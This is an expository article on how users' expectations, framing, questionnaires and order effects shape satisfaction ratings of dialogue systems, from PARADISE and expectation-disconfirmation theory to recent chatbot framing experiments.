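# How expectations, framing and order change users' satisfaction ratings of dialogue systems

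## What does a satisfaction rating of a dialogue system record?

A dialogue system is a program that talks or writes with a user over several turns. The best-known early one is ELIZA, a set of keyword rules that Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. Later systems included telephone services for train times and flight bookings, followed by today's chatbots, which run on large language models. Every dialogue system needs a rule for choosing what to say next, which researchers call the policy. In most current systems, training produces the policy by gradually adjusting it to increase a number called the reward.

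A satisfaction rating is a score that a user gives a system after using it, either on one question or as the sum of several. Developers often ask for ratings because measures such as call length can be ambiguous. A short call may have been efficient, or the user may have given up. In *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, Braggaar, Liebrecht and colleagues (2023) reviewed 122 studies and found that researchers set out to measure a wide variety of qualities and measured them in many different ways. The studies did not always report clearly what they measured or how. Satisfaction scores from two laboratories may therefore measure quite different things.

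Another difficulty arises even when the questionnaire stays the same. Users have expectations about how well a system will do, and these depend partly on framing, which is what they were told about the system. Framing can change even when the system doesn't. If expectations affect ratings, a rating doesn't measure the system alone.

The standard account of how satisfaction relates to a system's performance comes from *PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997), a framework for evaluating spoken dialogue systems. *PARADISE* assumes that a system should maximise something related to usability, and it uses users' satisfaction as an external indicator of it. Satisfaction depends on task success and on the costs of the dialogue, such as the number of utterances or of repairs after a misunderstanding. Performance is defined as α·N(κ) − Σ wᵢ·N(cᵢ), where κ is the chance-corrected agreement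 between the information that user and system exchanged and the information the task required, the cᵢ are the costs, and N rescales every measure to mean zero and standard deviation one. The weights α and wᵢ come from a linear regression on users' ratings. In a worked example with invented data, task success has a weight of .40 and repairs a weight of .78, and together they account for 92% of the variance in satisfaction. Once developers have the weights, they can predict satisfaction from the logs without asking users.

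Real users' ratings fit the formula less neatly. Hajdinjak and Mihelič (2006), in *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework*, applied it to two experiments with a telephone weather service, with 76 and 68 users, in which a hidden human did the speech understanding. The formula explained 58% of the variance in the first experiment and 26% in the second, after outliers were removed, and the two equations had no predictor in common. Evidently, much of what affected these users' scores was not in the formula, which includes nothing about what a user believed before calling.

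### Expectation inside the score

The questionnaires are another matter. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran a programme called Communicator, in which several groups built telephone systems for planning travel. Walker, Aberdeen and colleagues (2001), in *DARPA communicator dialog travel planning systems*, describe the data collection of June 2000. After each call, callers marked on a 5-point scale how far they agreed with five statements, which in substance were these:

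1. It was easy to get the information I wanted.
2. The system was easy to understand.
3. I knew what I could say or do at each point.
4. The system worked the way I expected.
5. I would like to use the system regularly.

The satisfaction score was the sum of the five answers and ranged from 5 to 25. The fourth statement makes expectation part of that score by design. The older eight-question PARADISE survey, which Hajdinjak and Mihelič reprint, already asked whether the system worked the way the user expected.

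Most callers probably read the statement loosely, as a question about whether the system worked properly. Answers to it correlated at .91 with the total, which supports this reading. Taken literally, the statement is an odd one to score, because a caller who expected a hopeless system and got one could strongly agree, while a caller who was pleasantly surprised could not.

The correlation of .91 is somewhat inflated because the total includes the expectation item itself. Even if the five items were unrelated, each would correlate with their sum at 1/√5, or about .45, assuming equal spread. If every pair of items correlated equally, a correlation of .91 with the total would require a pairwise correlation of about .79. The expectation item would then correlate at about .86 with the sum of the other four, so most of the association would remain after removing the overlap.

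This does not show that expectations drive satisfaction, because a user's good or bad overall impression may influence every answer. In the first weather experiment, the number of times the service had no forecast to give was the best predictor of both how users rated the clarity of the system's voice and how they answered about expected behaviour. Kate Hone and Robert Graham had objected in 2000 that adding up such items makes sense only with evidence that they all measure the same thing. A high correlation among the items partly answers that objection, but it does not show whether they measure the quality of the service or users' general mood about it.

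### A rating as a sum of terms

It helps to have a notation for the influences at work. Let a rating be

R = S + E + Q + O + U + ε

where S is the contribution of the service the user received, E that of the user's expectation, Q that of the questionnaire (its wording, scale and layout), O that of order (which systems or questions came earlier), U that of the user's own rating habits, and ε noise. A Communicator total of 17 might consist of 16 points for the service, 2 for a favourable expectation, minus 1 because the previous system was excellent, plus 1 because this caller is generous to everybody, and minus 1 of noise. It might also consist of 18 points for the service and minus 1 for expectation. The developer sees only the 17.

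This is only a device for exposition, and there are good reasons to doubt that the terms really combine by addition. The scale stops at 25, so a favourable expectation can add at most one point for a caller who would already give 24. The size or even the sign of E may also depend on S, if high expectations raise the ratings of a decent system and lower those of a poor one.

Still, researchers do fit models of this shape. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) write a rating as an overall mean plus a term for the dialogue, a term for the rater and a residual. To estimate how much each term varies, they recruited 124 crowd workers to read 200 conversations about films, with about five readers for each. For satisfaction, differences between dialogues made up only 30% of the variance in a single rating.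 The rest came from readers' strictness or leniency and from the residual. Averaging over five readers raised the dialogue's share to 69%. The raters only read the conversations, which were between two humans, so the percentages may not hold for people rating a system they have used. The model also has no counterpart to E. The researchers did not vary what the readers expected, so any effect of those expectations is hidden in the other terms.

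### Experience and report

E combines changes in a user's experience with changes in how she reports it, and either may occur without the other. A caller who has heard that a system is excellent may have a better time with it because she is more patient and a misheard word bothers her less. Or she may have the same experience as other callers but give a higher rating, out of politeness or because she takes "good" to mean "good for a machine".

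A third possibility is that the framing also changes S. If she expects the system to understand her, she may speak in longer sentences, which the system may handle better or worse. Ultes, Schmitt and Minker (2013), in *On Quality Ratings for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, borrow a distinction between quality of service, which covers what one can count in a log, such as the number of turns, and quality of experience, which covers the user's subjective side, including satisfaction. One can detect a change in service from a log, but a change in experience is harder to separate from a change in report, because the evidence for both usually comes from asking the same person.

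Asking a second question occasionally shows that a user's rating does not match their own assessment of the conversation. In *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, Chu, Ai and colleagues (2022) ran a field study in which 51 users asked their own questions of human helpers acting as a search system. Afterwards the users graded each conversation and could suggest improvements. One user named the same faults that outside readers had found, but still gave a high grade. This is only one case, but the mismatch is clear. Training a policy on grades ignores such mismatches, because a given grade produces the same reward whatever the user's reason for giving it.

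### Users and annotators

So far, "rating" has mostly meant a score given by someone who used the system. Much of the literature instead uses scores from annotators, who read a transcript or listen to a recording and judge how satisfied the user was or should have been. The two kinds of score often have the same name. For instance, *Simulating User Satisfaction for the Evaluation of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021) presents "user satisfaction" labels that 40 hired annotators assigned after reading the dialogues.

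How closely annotators' ratings match users' ratings seems to depend on what they judge. *Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019) reports a study in which eight people used Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. Annotators' ratings of single responses correlated at .76 with the users' ratings, but the correlation fell to .36 when both groups rated the interaction so far. The annotators also agreed much less with each other on the second task, so some of the drop reflects their unreliability rather than a real difference of view.

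Ultes and colleagues had more encouraging results with 38 users who made 128 calls to a bus information system. Expert and user ratings differed significantly but correlated at .66, and they recommend the cheaper expert ratings for most purposes. However, every call started from the top rating of 5, which in itself creates some agreement. The match looks worse with recent chatbots. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025), Numaya, Moriya and colleagues had people chat with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, then asked others to rate the transcripts as if they had been the users. The two groups' preference ratings correlated at .14 for conversations about emotional experiences and .35 for conversations about factual topics. In the search study by Chu and colleagues, users and readers gave a whole conversation the same grade in 33% of cases, or 62% if the top two grades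 are merged. Where their grades were far apart, users most often complained that replies were too short to be useful.

The choice between users and annotators matters more for studying expectations than these correlations suggest. An annotator was not told what the user was told about the system, and did not try another system just beforehand, as the user may have. The annotator's score therefore has the annotator's own E and O, not the user's. Replacing users with annotators may remove the effects being studied, so a null result from transcripts is weak evidence about people who used the system.

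Annotators can also miss whether the system did its job. Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, gave three annotators 150 transcripts in which a language model had played the customer of a shop or an airline. Of the conversations that the panel rated as satisfying, 57.5% had failed the customer's task, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample, so a favourable rating carried practically no information about success. Among the deliberately degraded systems, the panel gave its highest rating to a transcript that broke off mid-task. These results fit poorly with the link between satisfaction and task success in PARADISE, but they do not refute it, because the customers were simulated and a real customer would eventually find out that a booking had not gone through.

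### Two kinds of experiment and the size of an effect

To isolate one term of the sum, an experimenter varies it and tries to keep the others constant. There are two basic ways to do this.

In a between-subjects design, each participant tries only one condition. For example, one group reads that the chatbot is highly capable, the other reads nothing, and the experimenter compares their average ratings. Random assignment spreads generous and strict raters across both groups, which makes the groups alike in U on average, though in a small study they can differ considerably by chance.

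In a within-subjects design, each participant tries every condition. Subtracting one of a person's ratings from the other cancels U, to the extent that the person is equally generous both times, so the study needs fewer participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, a between-subjects study with two groups needs about 128 people total, while a within-subjects study may need only 34 if a person's two ratings correlate at .5. However, the within-subjects design introduces O, because each participant has to try one system before the other, as the Communicator callers did with a whole series of systems.

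Studies use different scales, so raw differences in points are hard to compare. Researchers usually compare the effect size d instead, which is the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation of the ratings within the groups. For example, in the invented data that Walker and colleagues give in PARADISE, eight users of system A rate it 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 2, 1 and 1 (mean 2), and eight users of system B rate it 6, 5, 6, 5, 1, 1, 2 and 2 (mean 3.5). The pooled standard deviation within the groups is 1.73, so d = 1.5 / 1.73 = 0.87. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

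With only sixteen people, even a large d is not yet reliable, and a gap of this size falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The averages also don't show that half of B's users were delighted and the other half were not. Some within-subjects studies divide instead by the standard deviation of the per-person differences in ratings, which can make the same gap look much bigger. If those differences had a standard deviation of 1, the gap of 1.5 points would give d = 1.5.

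Despite its drawbacks, a between-subjects design has a practical advantage in framing experiments. A participant who has read that a chatbot is brilliant cannot later rate it without having read that, and one who reads two contradictory descriptions of the same chatbot is likely to guess what the experiment is about.

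## How can an expectation raise or lower a rating?

A company's praise for its chatbot may raise or lower users' ratings. Users who expect a good chatbot may report a good one, which researchers call assimilation because the rating moves towards the expectation. Users may also feel let down and give lower ratings than they would have given after a modest description, which researchers call contrast because the rating moves away from the expectation.

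Both ideas come from research on consumers. *Advancing Theory of Consumer Satisfaction and Word-of-Mouth* (Schiebler, 2019) describes a 1965 experiment by Richard Cardozo in which people evaluated a pen. When getting the pen had taken little effort, people with high expectations liked it less than people with low expectations, which is contrast. When it had taken a lot of effort, the order reversed. Theorists have tried ever since to work out when to expect each effect.

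### Oliver's theory

The best-known attempt to explain this is expectation-disconfirmation theory, which Richard Oliver set out in *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions* (1980). Disconfirmation is the gap a user perceives between what they expected and what the system delivered. It is positive if the system did better than expected and negative if it did worse. In Oliver's model, the expectation sets a baseline for satisfaction, and the gap moves satisfaction up or down from there. His two-stage field study of flu vaccination supported the model, both for people who had the vaccine and for people who did not.

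Overselling a system therefore raises the baseline but also makes a negative gap more likely. In Newcastle University's guide to *expectation confirmation theory*, expectation has a positive link to satisfaction and a negative link to disconfirmation, which itself has a positive link to satisfaction. The signs of these links don't determine which effect is larger. Schiebler points out that in the simplest version of the theory the two effects cancel exactly, so satisfaction equals performance whatever the user expected. If a user expects 4 and gets 3, the baseline of 4 plus a gap of −1 gives 3. If she expects 2 and gets 3, the baseline of 2 plus a gap of 1 also gives 3.

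Oliver avoided this result by treating disconfirmation as a separate feeling. He proposed measuring it by asking people whether a product was better or worse than expected, and argued that their answers should be independent of the earlier expectation. Schiebler objects that Oliver also warned against promoting high expectations because they lead to disappointment. The objection seems right, since the warning makes sense only if raising an expectation changes disconfirmation.

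A user who expects a bad system and gets one is unlikely to be satisfied, even though there is no gap between her expectation and her experience. This objection appears in *Expectation confirmation theory*, an entry on the reference site TheorizeIt. Oliver's baseline partly deals with it, since a low baseline plus no gap still gives a low score. But people may also compare a system with what they want or with similar products they have used, as well as with what they predicted. A caller can fully expect a telephone service to mishear her and still be annoyed when it does. Performance may also affect satisfaction without any comparison. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Models of Consumer Satisfaction Formation*, Tse and Wilton (1988) found that perceived performance affected satisfaction directly, in addition to the effects of expectation and disconfirmation.

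### Why ratings might move towards an expectation or away from it

One explanation of assimilation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. Someone who has chosen a product and finds it disappointing can reduce the discomfort by judging it more kindly. This fits Cardozo's pen experiment, because disappointment is harder to admit after a lot of effort. However, as Schiebler notes, dissonance explains only half of assimilation. A product that turns out better than expected should cause its owner no discomfort, so dissonance doesn't explain why a low expectation would lower a rating. It also seems a poor fit for experiments in which participants neither chose nor paid for the chatbot they rate.

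A second explanation can account for both higher and lower ratings. People may treat an expectation as a hypothesis and pay more attention to evidence that confirms it, so that a user who has heard that a chatbot is poor notices its mistakes and one who has heard that it is excellent notices its good answers. This requires ambiguous evidence. Stephen Hoch and Young-Won Ha found in 1986 that advertising affected people's evaluations of a product only when their experience of it was ambiguous. If the same holds for dialogue systems, expectations should matter more when a chatbot gives advice that the user cannot easily check than when it books a train ticket and the user can see whether it arrived.

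The usual explanation of contrast is that people judge a thing by how much it differs from what they are used to. Lukewarm water feels cold to a hand that has just been in hot water. Oliver applied this to expectations and added that surprise makes people exaggerate the gap between what they expected and what they got.

Anderson (1973), in *Consumer Dissatisfaction*, considered four theories. One combines the two effects, holding that people play down a small gap between expectation and performance but exaggerate a large one. His results favoured this theory, because people could evaluate a product less favourably when expectations were too far above its performance than when the gap was somewhat smaller. Another theory, generalised negativity, holds that people find any mismatch unpleasant, even a good surprise, and that this lowers their opinion of the product.

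These theories make different predictions about overselling a system. If only assimilation occurs, the more the system is oversold, the higher its rating. If only contrast occurs, overselling lowers the rating. In the combined view, overselling raises the rating up to a point and then lowers it. Generalised negativity, which holds that every mismatch is unpleasant, predicts that both overselling and underselling lower the rating, whereas contrast predicts that underselling raises it. An experiment that only compares a glowing description with an accurate one therefore cannot distinguish generalised negativity from contrast. It also cannot distinguish the combined view from simple assimilation, unless the glowing description exaggerates enough that overselling starts to lower the rating.

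### A worked example

A formula makes the disagreement easier to see. It is only an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data:

R = q + (a − c)(e − q)

Here R is the rating, q is the service quality, e is the user's expectation on the same scale, and a and c are the strengths of assimilation and contrast. In the earlier sum of influences on a rating, q corresponds to the service term S and (a − c)(e − q) to the expectation term E. The other terms are left out.

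Suppose the quality is 3 on a 5-point scale, and one user expects 4 while another expects 2. If assimilation is stronger, with a − c = 0.3, the user who expected 4 gives 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.3 and the user who expected 2 gives 3 − 0.3 × 1 = 2.7. If contrast is stronger, with a − c = −0.3, the user who expected 4 gives 2.7 and the user who expected 2 gives 3.3. The sign of a − c therefore determines whether promising more or promising less raises ratings, and it would affect a policy that learns from ratings in the same way.

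Oliver's model takes this form, with a − c = 1 − k, if users start from their expectation e and add the gap q − e with weight k, which gives R = e + k(q − e). The two effects of overselling cancel when k = 1. Ratings show assimilation when users discount the gap (for example, k = 0.7) and contrast when they exaggerate it (for example, k = 1.3).

If developers improve their system while users' expectations stay the same, the formula implies that one extra point of quality raises the rating by 1 − (a − c), which is 0.7 points under assimilation and 1.3 under contrast. Ratings would then understate or overstate the improvement until users' expectations caught up.

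To represent the combined view, a − c has to fall as the gap grows. Let a − c = 0.4 − 0.4 × |e − q|, so that assimilation is stronger for gaps of less than one point and contrast for gaps of more than one point. With a quality of 3, the ratings are:

| Expectation (e) | Gap (e − q) | a − c | Rating (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −0.4 | 3.8 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
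| 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 2 | −0.4 | 2.2 |

Among expectations at or above the true quality, 3.5 gives the best rating. For a gap g above zero, the gain is 0.4g − 0.4g², which is largest at g = 0.5. A little overselling raises the rating because assimilation is strongest when the gap is small, but widening the gap weakens assimilation across all of it. The best expectation depends on how quickly a − c falls. If it fell half as fast, the best expectation would be 4. The best exaggeration gains 0.1 points, while a promise of 5 loses 0.8. Schiebler similarly advises marketers to exaggerate modestly.

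The top row of the table is a problem for that advice. A user who expects a terrible system (1) and gets a mediocre one rates it 3.8, far higher than any amount of overselling can achieve. Taken at face value, the combined view implies that gross understatement works best. There are at least two reasons to doubt this. Good surprises may have weaker effects than bad ones, whereas the formula treats them alike. People who expect a terrible system may also never try it, and so never rate it, though this matters less once a user is already in the conversation.

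### Experiments with a phone and a game

In *Too good to be bad*, Raita and Oulasvirta (2011) had 36 people take part in a usability test of an unfamiliar mobile device. Before the test, one group read a positive review, a second read a negative review and a third read nothing. Half of the participants then did easy tasks and half did hard ones. At the end of the test, those who had read the positive review rated the device significantly higher than both other groups did. This held even for the hard tasks, most of which the participants failed. *People more likely to enjoy new phone if expectations favorable, study finds* (2010), a news release about an earlier conference paper on the work, describes the users as forgiving the device its usability problems.

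This is assimilation, although under the combined view we would expect contrast. Someone who reads that a phone is excellent and then fails at most of what she tries with it has presumably met a large gap between expectation and experience. Perhaps she blamed herself or the tasks, and so felt a smaller gap than an observer would see.

The sample was small for a between-subjects experiment. If the groups were equal, each review had 12 readers, of whom only six did the hard tasks. With 12 people per group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is very large (d of about 1.2). This one could easily have missed moderate effects, including any from the negative review. A significant result from groups this small also tends to exaggerate the true difference, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

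*An Exploration of the Relation Between Expectations and User Experience* (Michalco, Simonsen and Hornbæk, 2015) reports results closer to the combined view. In two experiments, online crowd workers saw either a neutral review of a simple online game or one meant to influence their expectations, then played the game and rated it on several measures of user experience. When the game confirmed their expectations, they tended to move their ratings towards what they had expected. When its quality was inconsistent with their expectations, they tended to move their ratings away, and the ratings correlated with the level of disconfirmation. An expectation that matches the quality exactly cannot move a rating, so "confirmed" must include small gaps.

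Michalco and colleagues and Raita and Oulasvirta seem to disagree about large gaps between expectation and experience, possibly because people can tell how good a simple game is within a few minutes, while a person who struggles with a new phone can't be sure whose fault it is. That would fit the idea that expectations affect ratings most when the experience is ambiguous, but neither experiment tested this or involved a dialogue system. A chatbot could be as easy to judge as the game or as hard as the phone, depending on what people use it for.

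Overall, consumer research leans towards assimilation. Schiebler combined 183 samples totalling 46,228 people and found an average correlation of .29 between expectation and satisfaction. The correlation was .23 for products and .33 for services, which a dialogue system arguably resembles more. Perceived performance correlated much more strongly with satisfaction, at .65. Schiebler, Lee and Brodbeck later published the meta-analysis as a 2025 journal article, *Expectancy-disconfirmation and consumer satisfaction*.

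People often expect a good product to be good because it is, so the .29 correlation between expectation and satisfaction doesn't estimate what would happen if a company praised its product more. If expectation correlated at .45 with perceived performance, which correlates at .65 with satisfaction, a correlation of .45 × .65 = .29 would arise even if expectation had no effect of its own. But perceived performance is itself a judgement that expectations may have influenced, so controlling for it could remove some of the assimilation one wants to measure.

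Schiebler's own experiment avoided this problem by manipulating expectations and performance separately. The 269 participants saw other people's thumbs-up or thumbs-down recommendations, chose between products in an imaginary shop, and then learned their gains or losses as exact numbers. Satisfaction followed performance, and expectations had no detectable effect. Schiebler suspects that the exact numbers left no room for interpretation, which is plausible, but few chatbots give users such an exact measure of their results.

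### The trouble with subtracting scores

If we measure disconfirmation by subtracting the score people predict before using a system from the score they give afterwards, the result is hard to interpret. Suppose two groups use the same chatbot and both give it 3. One group had read a glowing description and predicted 4, while the other had read a modest description and predicted 2. The differences are −1 and +1, which look like disappointment and delight, but the descriptions changed only the predictions, not what people thought of the chatbot after using it.

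Subtracting the expectation from the rating can even make assimilation look like contrast. In the worked example with a − c = 0.3, the group that expected 4 gave 3.3 and the group that expected 2 gave 2.7. The differences are −0.7 and +0.7, so the group that gave the higher rating has the lower difference. In the formula, R − e equals (1 − (a − c))(q − e). As long as a − c is below 1, this is negative for every oversold system, whether overselling raised or lowered the rating.

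Correlations with a difference score can also mislead. If the scores before and after use were uncorrelated but had the same spread, their difference would still correlate at .71 with the later score and −.71 with the earlier one, simply because it is calculated from both. The difference is also noisier than the scores themselves. If each score has a reliability of .8 (the share of its variance that is not measurement error) and the two correlate at .5, the reliability of the difference is only (.8 − .5) / (1 − .5) = .6.

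Expectation and experience scores may not measure the same thing. In *Expected usability is not a valid indicator of experienced usability*, 57 participants saw screenshots of websites for 50 milliseconds, half a second or ten seconds and rated how usable the sites would be. They rated the sites again after doing tasks on them. The first ratings were a poor guide to the second. A rating after a 50-millisecond glimpse can hardly reflect more than the look of a page, so subtracting it from a rating made after a task does not give a meaningful gap.

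Asking people directly whether a system was better or worse than they expected, as Oliver recommended, only makes them do the subtraction themselves. They have to recall their expectation after finding out how things went, and their memory of it may have shifted to match the outcome. They may also just report whether they liked the system, as many Communicator callers probably did when they marked whether it had worked the way they expected. In Schiebler's meta-analysis, disconfirmation correlated with satisfaction at .60 when researchers asked about it directly and at .48 when they calculated it by subtraction. Schiebler concludes that disconfirmation and satisfaction are very closely related constructs. If so, a correlation between them is weak evidence of contrast. This limitation applies to some of Michalco and colleagues' findings.

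In an experiment that assigns descriptions at random, the simplest solution is to compare the ratings after use and leave the earlier ones out of the subtraction. Where researchers want to study the gap itself, Schiebler recommends keeping expectation e and perceived performance p as separate predictors and allowing for curves:

R = b₀ + b₁e + b₂p + b₃e² + b₄ep + b₅p²

A difference score forces b₁ to equal −b₂ and sets the last three terms to zero, which rules out the combined view in advance. Schiebler found five studies that used the fuller equation, including his own. Two found that only performance had an effect, and three found curved relationships. In one of those three, Susan Brown, Viswanath Venkatesh and Sandeep Goyal followed 1,113 users of information-sharing software and found assimilation for small gaps and contrast for large ones. Disappointments had a larger effect than pleasant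 surprises. Because they did not assign expectations at random, the users who expected a lot may have differed from the others in other ways.

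## Does describing a chatbot as more capable raise or lower its ratings?

Consumer research does not settle whether praising a chatbot raises or lowers its ratings. Two experiments have tested this with people who actually used a chatbot, and their results seem to conflict. In one, users who thought they had a better language model than they really had apparently continued to think more highly of it. In the other, users who had read a flattering description gave lower ratings than users who had read an unflattering one. The evidence that flattery lowers ratings is stronger, mainly because the second experiment directly tested ratings after use.

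### A landing page for the wrong model

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 crowd workers in the United States one of six language models to work with. The six were a weak, a middling and a strong model from both OpenAI (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5) and Anthropic (Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4).

Before starting, each participant saw a landing page that named a model and gave its release year, its knowledge cutoff date, and scores from 1 to 4 for reasoning, speed and creativity. The page also compared the model with the others in its family. The researchers paired every model with every page from its family and assigned nine people to each of the 18 combinations. Of the 162 participants, 54 saw the page for the model they used (Matched), 54 saw a page for a stronger model (Oversold) and 54 saw a page for a weaker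 one (Undersold).

Everyone then did three tasks in the same order. They recreated a target picture, wrote a message applying for a job selling office furniture, and turned strings of letters such as YOLD into funny acronyms. Each task required at least five minutes with the chatbot, and the best entry won $10.

Participants filled in two questionnaires at the start of the session and again at the end. One measures how useful and easy to use people find the chatbot, on a 5-point scale. The other measures perceived intelligence on a 7-point scale, with pairs of adjectives such as "foolish" and "sensible". Neither measures satisfaction directly, though usefulness and ease of use are close to it.

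The groups began with different expectations:

| Group | Expected usefulness and ease (1–5) | Expected intelligence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Oversold | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| Matched | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Undersold | 3.96 | 4.79 |

The difference between the Oversold and Undersold groups was d = 0.43 for usefulness and d = 0.66 for intelligence. Most of the gap in expected intelligence came from the Undersold group, and the Oversold group did not differ significantly from the Matched group on either scale. Perhaps people already assume a chatbot is fairly clever, so praise adds little. Experience with chatbots did not detectably change how strongly people reacted to the page.

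These figures probably understate the page's effect on expectations. Before use, participants can react only to the page, which is the same whether they are correctly or wrongly told they are getting GPT-5. A third of the Oversold group and a third of the Undersold group saw the page for a middling model. If we count one step between neighbouring pages, the average Oversold page was 1.33 steps above the average Undersold page, out of a possible 2. If expectations rise evenly with each step, expected intelligence would differ by about 1 point between the best and worst pages, compared with 0.67 between the two groups.

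Morabito and colleagues list the first questionnaires before the landing page in their procedure. If that was the real order, the page could not have affected the answers, and the gap in expected intelligence would be a chance result with odds of about one in a thousand. Everywhere else they treat the answers as reactions to the page, so the list is probably loosely worded.

### Did the gap survive use?

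According to Morabito and colleagues, Oversold participants lowered their ratings after use and Undersold participants raised theirs, but the gap between them did not fully close, which would be assimilation. However, they give no table of the three groups' average ratings after use and report no test of the difference between the groups, even in the appendix. They chart the average change in each group and plot the scores before and after use with all the groups pooled.

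They add to the confusion in their introduction, where they write that Oversold users rated models more favourably before use and less favourably after, and that the reverse held for Undersold users. Taken literally, this means that the gap between the groups reversed, which would be contrast. They probably mean that Oversold users lowered their own ratings after use, but the wording leaves unclear whether the gap shrank or reversed, which is the important question here.

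The researchers tested how far ratings moved. For a model of a given strength, the more a page undersold it, the more the user's impression improved. But this would happen even if the page had no lasting effect, because the change is the final rating minus the initial one. If everyone had ended up giving the model 5 for intelligence, ratings would have dropped by 0.46 points in the Oversold group and 0.33 in the Matched group, and risen by 0.21 in the Undersold group. These changes are in the same directions as those the researchers found, even though the groups' final ratings would be identical.

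The groups also used different models. Overselling a model meant showing users the page of a better one from the same family, which was impossible for the best model. As a result, two thirds of the Oversold group used the weakest models and none used the strongest, while two thirds of the Undersold group used the strongest and none used the weakest. Simply comparing the groups after use mixes the effect of the page with the effect of the model. The difference in models probably lowered the Oversold group's ratings, so if that group were still shown to give higher ratings, the evidence that overselling raises them would be stronger.

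The group comparisons of behaviour also cannot separate the effect of framing from that of model quality. On the acronym task, Oversold users sent more messages, which were shorter and closer together. Undersold users wrote fewer and longer ones, and an automatic classifier labelled more of them as collaborative and fewer as commands. Morabito and colleagues attribute these differences to framing, but people given a weak model may keep sending new prompts simply because its jokes are bad, whatever they read beforehand.

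The experiment could answer the question because it paired every model with every page. Researchers could predict the rating after use from the strength of both the real model and the model described on the page, then compare the two coefficients. But the test might not be very sensitive. If half of the initial gap remained and ratings had the same spread as before, a simple comparison of 54 Oversold with 54 Undersold users would have about a 20% chance of detecting it for usefulness and 40% for intelligence. A null result would therefore not rule out a lasting effect.

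### Expectations against performance

The paper's full title claims that users' evaluations of language models reflect expectations more than performance. To measure performance, the researchers had GPT-5 grade every picture, message and acronym against a set of criteria. Grades rose by 0.44 standard deviations with each step up in the real model's strength. Each step in framing, from Undersold to Matched to Oversold, had an estimated effect of 0.14, which was not significant (p = .276).

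The estimate is too imprecise to support Morabito and colleagues' conclusion that framing did not affect the quality of the work. Its 95% interval is compatible with Oversold users doing anywhere from about 0.2 standard deviations worse to 0.8 better than Undersold users with the same model.

They then ask which of three things predicted how a participant's impression changed between the start and the end of the session. One was the grade that GPT-5 gave the participant's work. Another was whether the model had met expectations, which participants marked after each task as "fell short", "met" or "exceeded". The last was the change in self-efficacy, meaning how confident participants felt about doing the tasks with the chatbot. The researchers entered each predictor in a regression of its own and standardised everything, so the coefficients are simply correlations:

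| Predictor | Change in usefulness and ease | Change in perceived intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Graded performance | −.01 | .11 |
| Expectations met | .47 | .50 |
| Change in self-efficacy | .47 | .36 |

The two coefficients for performance are not significant, and the other four are, at p < .001.

None of the three predictors measures what the participant expected, so this is weaker support for the title than it first appears. "Expectations met" measures disconfirmation with a direct question and the outcome measures it by subtraction, so we would expect the two to be related. Morabito and colleagues reply that the association is informative because people gave the two answers at different times, on different scales and about different things (a single task and the whole session). That is partly right, but both answers still compare the same person's experience with the same person's expectation.

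A model can also fail to meet expectations because it performed badly. If so, "expectations met" partly reflects how well the user thought the model performed, and comparing it with GPT-5's grades means comparing two judgments of quality, the user's and GPT-5's.

GPT-5's grades did not closely match human ratings. Three people rated a sample of the work, and their average ratings correlated with GPT-5's grades at .58 for pictures, but only .17 for messages and .16 for acronyms. The human raters did not agree much with each other either. The stronger models earned significantly better grades only for messages and acronyms, the tasks where GPT-5 agreed least with the human raters. For pictures, model strength made no significant difference (p = .52), although the main text reports an improvement across all three tasks. GPT-5 was also one of the six models whose work it graded.

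Noise in grades makes real relationships harder to detect. If GPT-5's grades correlated at .4 with quality as users perceived it, and perceived quality correlated at .3 with the change in impression, the grades would correlate with the change at .4 × .3 = .12. A study of 162 people would have only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a correlation that small. The reported correlation for perceived intelligence, .11, is close to this value. The −.01 for usefulness fits less well, but its 95% interval reaches .14 and so includes .12.

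*Trapped by Expectations* (Liu, Karimnazarov and White, 2025), a larger study, found a much weaker link between met expectations and satisfaction when the outcome was a satisfaction rating rather than a change in satisfaction. In the study, 450 crowd workers used ChatGPT to work on a question, such as how to rank three diets or whether cities should have surveillance cameras. After every response, they marked whether it exceeded, met or fell short of their expectation. The share of responses that exceeded expectations correlated at .17 with satisfaction with the whole session, and the share that fell short at −.14. These correlations account for 2 to 3% of the variance in satisfaction, compared with 22 to 25% for the coefficients of .47 and .50 in the study by Morabito and colleagues. The time participants took to write their prompts predicted satisfaction slightly better, at .19.

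The two studies differ in too many ways to attribute the discrepancy to the change scores alone. Judging a single response differs from judging a whole task. Liu and colleagues also did not manipulate expectations, so their correlations are weak evidence about cause. Frequent users of ChatGPT were more likely to mark its responses as meeting or exceeding expectations. This might be because they knew what to expect, because they wrote better prompts, or because people who dislike ChatGPT don't become frequent users.

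The fixed order of tasks also makes the landing-page experiment harder to interpret. Users' judgements of whether the model had met their expectations on the acronym task predicted their overall change in impression much better (.50 and .47) than the same judgements about the job application did (.16 and .19). Morabito and colleagues point out that the acronym task was the most open-ended and also the last. Users may care more about a model's help when there is no right answer, or they may have remembered the acronym task better when they filled in the final questionnaires because they had just done it.

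The researchers did not correct their p-values for the number of tests. After a standard correction for the six between-group comparisons of expectations, Oversold and Undersold users still differ significantly in how intelligent they expected the chatbot to be, but not in how useful they expected it to be. The four strong regression coefficients would remain significant under any reasonable correction.

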